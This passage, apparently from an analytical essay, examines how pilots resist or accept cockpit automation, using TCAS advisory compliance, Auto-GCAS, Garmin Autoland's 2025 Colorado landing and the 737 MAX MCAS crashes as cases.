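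EUROCONTROL thought about 38% of the answers might be legitimate. ICAO's exception for the safety of the aircraft covers 14% of all answers, which cited closeness to the ground, another warning that took priority, or the limits of what the aircraft could do. The other 24% cited advisories that were too short, came during approaches to parallel or closely spaced runways, or were false in the pilots' view.

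Counting the last group as legitimate is generous. Its six pilots said they distrusted the system, but that does not show the system was wrong. The Three Mile Island operators also distrusted the automatic cooling. Without these six answers, the legitimate share falls to about a third.

A case from the EUROCONTROL study shows that being close to the ground can justify resisting an order. The crew of a CRJ200 regional jet had abandoned a landing because an Airbus A320 was taking off from the same runway. As the Airbus climbed towards them, TCAS ordered the CRJ200 to descend. The pilot could see the Airbus and judged that descending would bring his aircraft dangerously close to the terrain, so he kept turning away. The two aircraft came within 0.17 nautical miles (about 300 metres) horizontally and 260 feet vertically of each other. TCAS does not issue orders to descend below about 1,100 feet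 above the ground, but a crew may know things about the terrain that this limit does not take into account.

### Why seeing the other aircraft is not enough

Under ICAO rules, having the other aircraft in sight does not justify ignoring an advisory based on radio signals, even though it seems like a good reason. One reason for the rule is that a pilot has little chance of confirming in a few seconds that the aircraft in view is the one that triggered the advisory, or of judging where it is going.

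The crew of an Avro RJ100 airliner made the second mistake on approach to land. A controller had told them about an ultralight aircraft ahead, and they could see it. When TCAS ordered a climb, the pilot believed the ultralight was already above him and decided to pass underneath. The ultralight was 200 feet below him. The RJ100 descended through its height, and the two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

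Another reason for the rule is that the other crew may be relying on the manoeuvre. On 20 November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 was descending towards a Thomas Cook Boeing 757 when TCAS ordered the Finnair crew to climb and the Thomas Cook crew to descend. The Finnair crew had the other aircraft in sight and descended faster instead of climbing. The Thomas Cook crew, who had obeyed, then had to reverse and climb.

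It is less clear how often noncompliance matters. In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an advisory, so there was usually no second manoeuvre to disrupt. The designers have also improved how the system handles noncompliance. The current version, 7.1, can reverse the orders when one crew is not complying, provided at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach. The previous version could fail to reverse them if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as can happen when both descend together.

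The survey does not show whether pilots who rely on their eyes are protecting their authority or acting because they believe they have better information. The RJ100 pilot was clearly misinformed. But pilots who know the rule and still prefer their own judgement are also claiming the right to decide, which the rule has taken from them. As with the drivers who objected to blocked steering, a simulator experiment could distinguish these motives by showing pilots the dangerous aircraft and its path and checking whether they still ignored the order.

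Other cases more clearly suggest that pilots lacked information. A Boeing 777 crew received an order to descend through the height of a Cessna jet that was climbing below them. They levelled off instead, because descending towards the other aircraft seemed dangerous. They did not realise that TCAS sometimes orders aircraft to cross heights because it predicts that this will leave more room between them. Only around 30% of the surveyed pilots had practised such crossing orders in training.

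Confusing wording can also lead pilots to fail to follow an order. An earlier version of TCAS used the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant climbing or descending more slowly. Many pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced the command with "Level off, level off". Pilots who misunderstood the old command were not resisting on purpose, so a clearer instruction was a better remedy than stricter discipline.

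Pilots may also delay because so many advisories seem unnecessary. Orders to level off made up 65% of the first advisories in the radar study. Typically, both crews intend to stop at their assigned heights, 1,000 feet apart, but TCAS intervenes because it detects the closing speed and has no information about their intentions. A crew about to level off anyway regards this as a nuisance activation. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often put off their response until they reach the assigned height. This form of resistance is usually harmless unless one of the crews has misunderstood its clearance.

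When a first TCAS advisory has created enough room, a second often tells the crew to level off so that they do not stray too far. By Method A, 46% of crews were still climbing or descending more than this second advisory allowed after 8 seconds. The researchers suggest that these crews wanted extra distance from the other aircraft. Some may only have been slow, but they were continuing a manoeuvre that TCAS itself had ordered, so it is hard to explain their behaviour as simply dislike of following TCAS or defence of their own plan.

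### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Airbus has developed a function called AP/FD TCAS that carries out the advisory automatically. It is named after the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. If the autopilot is on when an advisory comes, the function brings the aircraft to the required vertical speed. For an order to climb or descend, it adds 200 feet per minute to that speed, which makes the response easier for the crew to monitor. Once the conflict is over, it guides the aircraft back to the selected height. If the autopilot is off, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by following the flight director.

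When the autopilot is on, the automatic function flies the manoeuvre itself, but the crew can still override it. A crew that hesitates still gets the full manoeuvre, and a crew that disagrees has to take the controls back. In the EUROCONTROL survey, 81% of the pilots who described not following an advisory had either made no manoeuvre or made one that was too weak. The function should therefore help most with surprise, slow reactions and half-hearted responses, and least with pilots who are sure they can see a better way out. Unlike some systems that take the controls unasked, it also leaves the crew free to refuse an order that would take them into the ground.

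EUROCONTROL's experts rated the automatic function far above the alternatives. They listed the ways a crew might fail to follow an advisory, from not noticing it to using the wrong controls, and scored how well each remedy would work. The automatic function scored 49 points, training pilots to follow advisories and enforcing the procedures scored 12, and more varied TCAS training scored 4. The experts relied on judgement rather than measurement, and scored each remedy on its own.

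The benefit also depends on how the aircraft is being flown, because in fully manual flight the function only shows the pilot what to do. In the survey, pilots were flying at least partly by hand in 41% of the cases where they did not follow the advisory, compared with 30% of the cases where they did. The radar study found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft overall, but it did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it, so it cannot show how much difference the function makes in practice.

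In 2017 EUROCONTROL reported that the function was available on all Airbus models except the A340, and thought patents would probably keep other manufacturers from offering it soon.

Another approach is to issue fewer unnecessary orders. A second Airbus function reduces vertical speed after a traffic advisory if the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, so an order to level off may never be needed. ACAS X, a family of successors to TCAS whose development the FAA has funded since 2008, addresses the problem more generally. Engineers calculate in advance the best action for a very large number of situations, weighing the danger of a collision against the disruption of needless alerts and reversals. The aircraft looks up the answer in flight. If pilots delay because they have learned that most advisories are unnecessary, issuing fewer unnecessary ones should improve compliance without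 taking more authority from pilots.

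## Aircraft that take over to avoid the ground or to land

A collision-avoidance order is useless if the pilot is unconscious, and may not be enough if the pilot is slow or unconvinced. Two other aviation systems take the controls themselves. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls a fighter jet out of a dive and then returns control to the pilot. Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it. Fighter pilots were long reluctant to give a computer that much control of their aircraft. In Autoland's first real emergency, the crew let it keep flying although they could have taken over, and other pilots criticised them for it.

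### Pulling up at the last moment

Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots may do this when they are distracted or disoriented, or when they faint from a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an account by one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics in which such accidents caused 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

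Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. It repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. Navigation instruments locate the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the aircraft's path, using a model of how it would fly an automatic recovery.
3. It extracts from the map a profile of the ground that the aircraft could hit.
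4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

The engineers had to decide how early the pull-up should start. They measured this in time, whereas earlier researchers had looked for a minimum height. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team concluded from these flights that pilots would regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, an interval the team called the nuisance budget.

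An invented example shows how small it is. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 500 knots, or 844 feet per second. It is losing height at

844 × sin 30° = 422 feet per second.

At constant speed, a 5 g pull-up from this dive uses about 730 feet of height, so it must begin at least that far above the ground. The nuisance budget adds 1.5 × 422 = 633 feet, so the automatic recovery should not begin above about 1,360 feet. The real heights would be greater, because the aircraft also needs time to roll upright and build up the pull.

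An alert fighter pilot will normally have pulled up before the system takes over, so its long wait is less alarming than that of automatic brakes. If the aircraft is still diving, the pilot's inaction is good evidence that something is wrong. This keeps the share of wrong takeovers low without a sensor to check whether the pilot is conscious. The system also does only what the pilot has failed to do, which fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture about acceptance.

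Pulling up this late leaves a thin safety margin. The 1.5 seconds must cover every error in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted recovery, and they leave no time for a second attempt. An earlier pull-up would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

The designers ranked their priorities to settle this kind of conflict. The system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions, in that order. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense, even though it is the system's purpose, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and according to Niedober and colleagues, they had switched off earlier ground-warning systems because of nuisance warnings.

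The engineers also used the nuisance budget to argue against relying on warnings. Earlier research had shown that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning must therefore sound at least 2 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could begin, which is half a second too early to avoid being a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no ground-collision warning can be free of nuisance activations, and that only automating the recovery solves the problem.

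The argument depends on pilots objecting to an early warning as much as to an early pull-up, and they may not, since a warning leaves them free to carry on. Even so, a study for the US Defense Department in 2005–06 found that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite the addition of many warning systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond to one by pulling the wrong way.

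### Who has the final say in the dive

The system took 30 years to enter service. Engineers began in 1984 with an experimental F-16 and a radar altimeter, which measures only the height above the ground directly below. They added digital terrain maps between 1990 and 1992. By 1996 the US Air Force had no money left for the project, and Sweden joined to keep it going. A version that worked across the aircraft's full range of flight conditions followed in 1998, but the Air Force put it into service only in 2014.

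Pilots' opposition was only part of the reason Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, was adopted slowly. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that early data storage could not hold the data an operational aircraft needed, and that the savings from losing fewer aircraft eventually persuaded the Pentagon. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and the 2005–06 study concluded that fighter units could not do so without Auto-GCAS.

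Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Test flights showed that this was dangerous. Mark Skoog of NASA recalled that during hard pull-ups, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of additional feet. In the invented dive above, the aircraft would descend about 127 feet if it simply continued for 0.3 seconds. It would lose more height if the pilot pushed the wrong way, because that would also steepen the dive.

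The team changed its attitude because of these results and discussions with test pilots of the F-22, another fighter. The final design ignores the pilot's attempts to roll or yaw the aircraft during the recovery. The pilot can pull up harder, up to the point where the wings would stall, and can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds (about 85 newtons) of force.

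This design firmly protects the recovery from small or accidental inputs but still lets a pilot stop it deliberately. Unlike the force threshold in the automatic-steering experiments, a separate switch can filter out reflexes without making deliberate corrections much harder, because a startled pilot is unlikely to press it by accident and one who has decided to cancel needs only one movement. The remaining weakness is time, since a pilot who cancels wrongly, even briefly, may have no height left to change course.

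A rescue in May 2016 shows why the design lets the pilot pull harder during an automatic recovery. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) gives the account of a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, who fainted during an air combat exercise over the south-western United States. His vision usually narrowed first, but this time he had no warning. When he came round, his instructor was calling "recover" and the ground was approaching fast. He pulled back on the stick, but the automatic recovery had already begun. His pull added to the manoeuvre, so the system did not need to block it.

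### What the test pilots and engineers thought

Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 experimental test pilots before Auto-GCAS entered service. The pilots, 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65, had all flown the system. The researchers gave them an online questionnaire, interviewed them and observed some of their work.

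The researchers had expected pilots to dislike an aircraft that could take control from them. But when asked for the highest level of automation they would accept, 65% of the pilots chose the seventh of ten levels, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the project the same question, and 80% gave the same answer. The engineers also guessed how pilots would reply, and the largest group, 46%, guessed correctly.

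The lack of nuisance activations was the main reason test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which reports on pilots from the same research project. They also valued the system's record in tests and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled the one they had learned. In interviews, they said the system did not step in before they would have acted themselves.

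This suggests that much of the original opposition was to wrong takeovers rather than to all takeovers. Pilots who had demanded final authority came to accept briefly losing some of it once they believed the computer would not interrupt them needlessly. Authority may still have mattered to them, because the same design also kept the takeover short and gave them a switch to end it, and nobody tested these features separately.

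Experience with the system also affected pilots' trust. Koltai and colleagues asked pilots to mark on a graph how capable they thought the system was and how much they trusted it, both at first and at the time of the study, and eleven did. They tended to start with less trust than the system's capability deserved and end only slightly below the right level. The pilots called this "healthy skepticism" and said their training encouraged it. Since they were rating their own past attitudes, some may have remembered more of a change than there was.

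Some remaining attitudes could lead pilots to switch the system off. Several pilots said Auto-GCAS would be good for other pilots but that they did not need it themselves. Some decision makers still believed that good pilots do not crash, and one saying was that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore presented Auto-GCAS as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

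Pilots who believe that good pilots do not crash could also find an activation embarrassing, and fear of embarrassment would be a form of fear of blame. Ocho and his instructor travelled to the test base at NASA's request to discuss what had happened, and the testers treated his survival as a success. His case is only slightly reassuring, though, because he had fainted, which is easier to excuse than failing to notice the ground.

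False information also caused distrust. Koltai and colleagues heard rumours that Auto-GCAS had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft that crashed did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. The military's many similar acronyms may have added to the confusion, and the researchers thought opponents might have spread some of the rumours.

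The opposite danger is that pilots come to rely on the system. Three of the 15 said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had already been more comfortable flying lower because of it. The test pilots also disagreed about a display in which two arrowheads move towards each other and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. The arrowheads give pilots a chance to recover first, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can go. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the display off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted it on.

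Such reliance would undermine the reason for pulling up late. The design works because attentive pilots turn away before the computer does. If pilots start treating the automatic pull-up as their normal limit, a continuing dive is no longer a sign that the pilot is in trouble, and pilots will routinely use up a margin meant for errors in the map and instruments.

These studies do not show how ordinary squadron pilots react. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS, which may have made them more favourable to it. Ocho's instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was an operational pilot. He praised the system, and he too said it was important that it not interfere with what pilots were trying to do, but he had just watched it save his student.

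Thuloweit reports that Auto-GCAS had saved four pilots by August 2016. Lockheed Martin later counted 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since late 2014. That count is undated but appears beside text from about 2019, when more than 600 US Air Force F-16s had the system and Lockheed Martin began adding it to the F-35. The company has an interest in the result, and its count covers only successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Based on tests and past crashes, engineers predicted that the system would prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record.

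### A landing system for pilots who cannot fly

Auto-GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, whereas Garmin's Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway, unless somebody cancels it. The idea for Autoland came from the crash of a Learjet in South Dakota on 25 October 1999, which killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots did not get the oxygen they needed and did not respond to air traffic controllers for nearly four hours before the aircraft came down.

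A passenger or pilot can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, a Garmin function that automatically flies the aircraft to a lower altitude when cabin pressure is low. Autoland then chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It flies there while broadcasting by radio what the aircraft will do, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

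Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but regulators require suitable navigation aids at the airport and two or three copies of critical equipment. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that these requirements would have made Garmin's automatic landing system too expensive for the small aircraft it was meant for. Garmin argued that a system used only in emergencies could be less reliable, because an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed will probably crash without it. American and European regulators generally agreed. Garmin still had to test the system extensively, and won the first approval in May 2020.

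This argument depends on who would otherwise fly. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 emergencies. If an untrained passenger would crash in 900 of those 1,000, Autoland prevents 899 crashes. If two healthy pilots would crash only once in 100,000 emergencies, using Autoland instead makes a crash 100 times as likely. Straub would not say which standards the regulators had relaxed, so outsiders cannot replace the invented crash rate with a real one.

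### The landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, to move a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, to another airport. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically.

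Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled Autoland, but they left it on. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and began broadcasting a message that included the words "pilot incapacitation", the runway and the number of minutes to landing. Another pilot in the area, Ryan Barstad, heard these broadcasts on the emergency frequency. He then heard a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask report a loss of cabin pressure. The man made only a couple of calls.

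The crew had trouble correcting the message because Autoland kept the radios on the emergency frequency. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* reports that another pilot told them over the radio, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland." The restriction suits a frightened passenger, who should not be changing radio settings. Garmin had thought hard about passengers, and designed a touchscreen partly to keep their hands away from the flight controls, but it had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want.

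The airport's controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. He cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The aircraft landed safely at 2:19 p.m., 36 minutes after take-off, and emergency crews found nobody who needed treatment. News outlets, including the German technology site heise, reported that the pilot was unconscious. Heise later corrected its story, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

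### Good judgement or misuse?

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the crew made their choice because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He also pointed out that Autoland was all or nothing. The crew monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Townsley said they had acted under a US rule that lets the pilot in command depart from other rules as far as an emergency requires.

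The cloud, mountains and ice are good reasons to accept help with the flying, but the unknown cause is a more doubtful one. If the crew feared another failure, they had reason to keep their workload low, but also to distrust a system designed for a healthy aircraft with an incapacitated pilot.

In *He Says, She Says*, Casey and Casey, two married flight instructors, disagree about the case. Joe Casey does not consider it a true rescue, because he thinks the pilots would have landed safely without Autoland. In his experience, pilots training for a loss of cabin pressure do best when they take the controls at once and worst when they start pressing buttons. This does not quite fit the Colorado crew, who put on their masks immediately and pressed no button to start the system. More broadly, he worries that other pilots will learn to rely on automation when they ought to fly. Even so, he says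 the crew did a good job and that he knows of no rule they broke.

Deanna Casey thinks the crew made a sound decision, though not the only sound one. She would probably have taken over herself, and she expects future training to encourage pilots to do so. A crew that cancels Autoland can choose the airport and tell controllers what is really happening, which in this case would have spared the emergency services some effort. But she objects to critics who judge the crew from a quiet room with all the facts in front of them.

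The critics' best evidence of misuse is the flight manual, which, according to The Air Current, limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA adds that partially incapacitated pilots may use it. By the crew's own account, they were not even partially incapacitated. But they did not switch Autoland on, and the emergency rule could excuse a departure from the manual. The dispute is therefore about whether the emergency required them to leave the system flying after they had put on their masks.

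The landing also made work for people on the ground. Readers who commented on Niles's article, *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*, complained that controllers had cleared airspace and rescuers had turned out for pilots who were well. One compared it to making a false emergency call. Another replied that withdrawing the emergency message in flight would have confused controllers further, and that the crew would have had to declare a second emergency if the trouble returned. Some readers doubted that the cabin had lost pressure at all. The crew flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin, which is consistent with a pressure fault but does not prove one.

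The crew's decision is easiest to defend in the first minutes, when they had just put on masks and could not know what else was wrong. It became harder to defend as the aircraft descended and continued to fly normally, because the danger from thin air passed and the crew had time to assess the situation. Yet the closer they came to the runway, the riskier it would have been to take over from an automatic approach that was going well. If they were going to cancel, the best time was probably after the danger from thin air had passed but before they neared the runway.

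Having to cancel all of Autoland to change one part of it may have influenced the pilots. The system correctly worked out how to reach the airport but misjudged the pilots' condition. To correct that error on the tower's frequency, they also had to give up the automatic flying. Auto-GCAS at least lets a pilot strengthen the recovery without cancelling it. An override that works only on the whole system can discourage operators from correcting a small mistake, or lead them to give up help they need.

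### Who answers for the landing

Under US rules the pilot in command is responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, even while Autoland is flying. The Air Current argues that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. The flight manual described Autoland only in general terms and did not mention, for example, that it cannot abandon a landing and try again. It was also unclear whether any operator had formally trained its pilots to work with the system.

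The Colorado crew had time to use their authority, unlike the operators whom Inagaki and Sheridan hesitated to blame. But they may not have known when the machine could fail, which would have made their authority to intervene less useful. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, a company developing a more fully automated aircraft, told The Air Current that his engineers ask what information or capability a person needs before anyone can hold that person accountable. By that standard, Garmin, the operator and the regulators who approved the manual would have shared responsibility for a crash.

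Fear of blame could favour either choice. If the crew had cancelled Autoland and then crashed, they would have been accused of switching off a working safety system. They left it on and landed safely, but still faced complaints that they had not done their job. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the case, so their employer's statement is the only account of why they left it on.

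Pilots of Cirrus light aircraft have faced similar criticism. Cirrus introduced a parachute for the whole aircraft in 1998, and some pilots have used it when they might have landed normally. The company now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since 2002, and using it has become accepted. Autoland may follow the same course, but one of Niles's readers pointed out the important difference that pilots can switch Autoland off. Because they can do this throughout the flight, others can ask afterwards why they did not.

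The FAA said that it was investigating and might update training and procedures, but it does not appear to have published any findings. Garmin said it would use what it learned from the people involved to improve the system. More crews may soon face the same choice. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, October 2026) reported that the system was available on more than 15 models, including twin-engine jets for the first time. Garmin could remove part of the difficulty by letting pilots confirm that they are conscious and use the radio while Autoland continues to fly.

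## The Boeing 737 MAX and resistance that was right

Autoland was wrong about the condition of the Colorado pilots but flew their aircraft well. On the Boeing 737 MAX, automation repeatedly pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's path, and the pilots fought it. They were right to resist, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had resisted automation that was working correctly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

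### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that lowered the nose of the 737 MAX by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this kind of adjustment trimming, and an aircraft in trim holds its path without anyone pushing or pulling the control column. Boeing added MCAS because it found that the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if that angle becomes too steep.

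KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, explains how MCAS worked. It acted when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots could stop or reverse the trim movement with electric switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. A faulty sensor could keep this cycle going indefinitely.

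Boeing had also disabled an override that pilots would have used without thinking. On the 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this override whenever MCAS was active. That left pilots with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. Either one disconnected the trim motor, which stopped MCAS but also took away electric trim, so pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

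Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. A summary of the Indonesian investigation, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), calls it an "undisclosed automatic pitch down system". But inspectors from Indonesia's aviation regulator had discussed it at a Boeing plant in April 2017, when they were deciding whether to accept the aircraft's American certificate.

### The crew that switched it off

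On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer on Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a nearly new 737 MAX. On the next two flights, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. Investigators never recovered the replacement sensor, but they showed that the repair shop could have introduced such an error by leaving a switch on a test instrument in the wrong position. The shop's standard checks would not have caught the error.

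That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down for 10 seconds, and they trimmed it back. This happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

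The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what the crew did next in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Switching the power back on had shown the captain that the automatic trim was causing the problem, even though he had no description of MCAS.

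The next crew did not benefit from this discovery. The captain reported in the log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that controls how heavy the column feels, but the entry did not mention the automatic trimming. An engineer worked on the air-pressure sensors and an electrical connector, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released it at 2:30 the next morning.

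### Eleven minutes over the Java Sea

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted. Over the next 40 seconds, the first officer called out a take-off configuration warning, a brake warning, and disagreements between the airspeed indicators and between the altimeters. He asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the answer was not an independent check, because the controller's screen almost certainly showed the figure the aircraft was transmitting.

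About two minutes into the flight, the flaps were fully up and the automatic trim ran nose-down for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed back and had the flaps extended again. MCAS cannot act with the flaps out, so the crew had unknowingly overridden it for more than two minutes. Then the flaps came up again, with no discussion of them on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

From that point the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain was flying during the first 21 automatic commands, which spanned a little over five minutes. He countered them one after another and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

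Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the wrong checklist. Less than a minute after take-off, the captain had asked him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. He began reading the written checklist almost four minutes later, after saying he could not find it. The checklist dealt with false speed readings, which the crew did have, but did not tell them to cut off the trim. Controllers kept interrupting with new headings.

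Ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over. Until then, the captain had usually brought the stabiliser back above 5 on a scale that runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. The first officer also trimmed nose-up, but too briefly.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim in reply | Lowest stabiliser position | First officer's pull on the column |
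|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

In these four exchanges, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for 10. With the flaps up, MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches did, so the imbalance in stabiliser movement was even greater. The pull on the column exceeded the certification-test limits of 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a long one. MCAS had just started again when the recording ended.

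### Switching it off too soon

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the 737 MAX flight manual describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim. Pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without being commanded, and leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, shortly after Ethiopian 302 took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement, and about five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed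 the cutout switches and apparently used them.

Cutting power to the electric trim stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back. They could relieve the force only by turning the trim wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft flies faster and the air presses harder on the stabiliser. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two very short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, so the power was almost certainly back on. The crew had probably restored it because they needed the motor to move the stabiliser. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft began to dive.

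The captain on the flight to Jakarta had also restored the power, but he cut it again when the problem returned. His crew had countered several automatic movements electrically before they first used the switches. The order mattered because a crew that used electric trim to remove the force before cutting the power would have had much less trimming to do by hand with the wheel. The Ethiopian crew had no switch that disabled only the automatic trim. As with Autoland, they could reject the part that was wrong only by giving up a part they needed.

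### Fighting something without knowing what it is

The pilots resisted because the nose was dropping near the ground, and they raised it as they would have after a gust of wind. Nothing in the recordings suggests that they objected to losing authority. They resisted so ineffectively because they lacked information, especially on Lion Air 610, where the captain spent minutes undoing the automatic movements without using the switches that would have stopped them.

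MCAS was hard to recognise even for a pilot who was watching the controls. On a 737 the trim wheels often turn by themselves, because another function, Speed Trim, adjusts the stabiliser during take-off and climb. Investigators who tried both in a simulator found that MCAS behaved similarly. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But the movement stopped each time a pilot countered it with the trim switches, which made it look less like the fault pilots had trained for.

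Repetition also made small lapses dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pilot fully corrects 95% of automatic movements and that each attempt is independent. The chance of correcting all 26 is

0.95²⁶ = 0.26.

A single incomplete correction may not be fatal, but the remaining error carries over to the next wrong movement, as it did on Ethiopian 302. Even if a pilot's chance of overriding each wrong movement (*d* in the earlier formula) is high, the chance of overriding all of them can be low.

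An undisclosed takeover is therefore harmful mainly because it keeps the operator from seeing the right response. The drivers studied by Fricke and colleagues also resisted without knowing that a system had acted, but their system was helping them. Operators who don't know about a takeover may be right or wrong to resist it, but they are left responding to its effects rather than its cause. Ethiopian 302 suggests that disclosure in a manual is not enough. The FAA had published the effects and the remedy, and the crew found the switches, but no cockpit signal identified MCAS, and the remedy disabled the electric trim they needed.

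### Crew performance or design?

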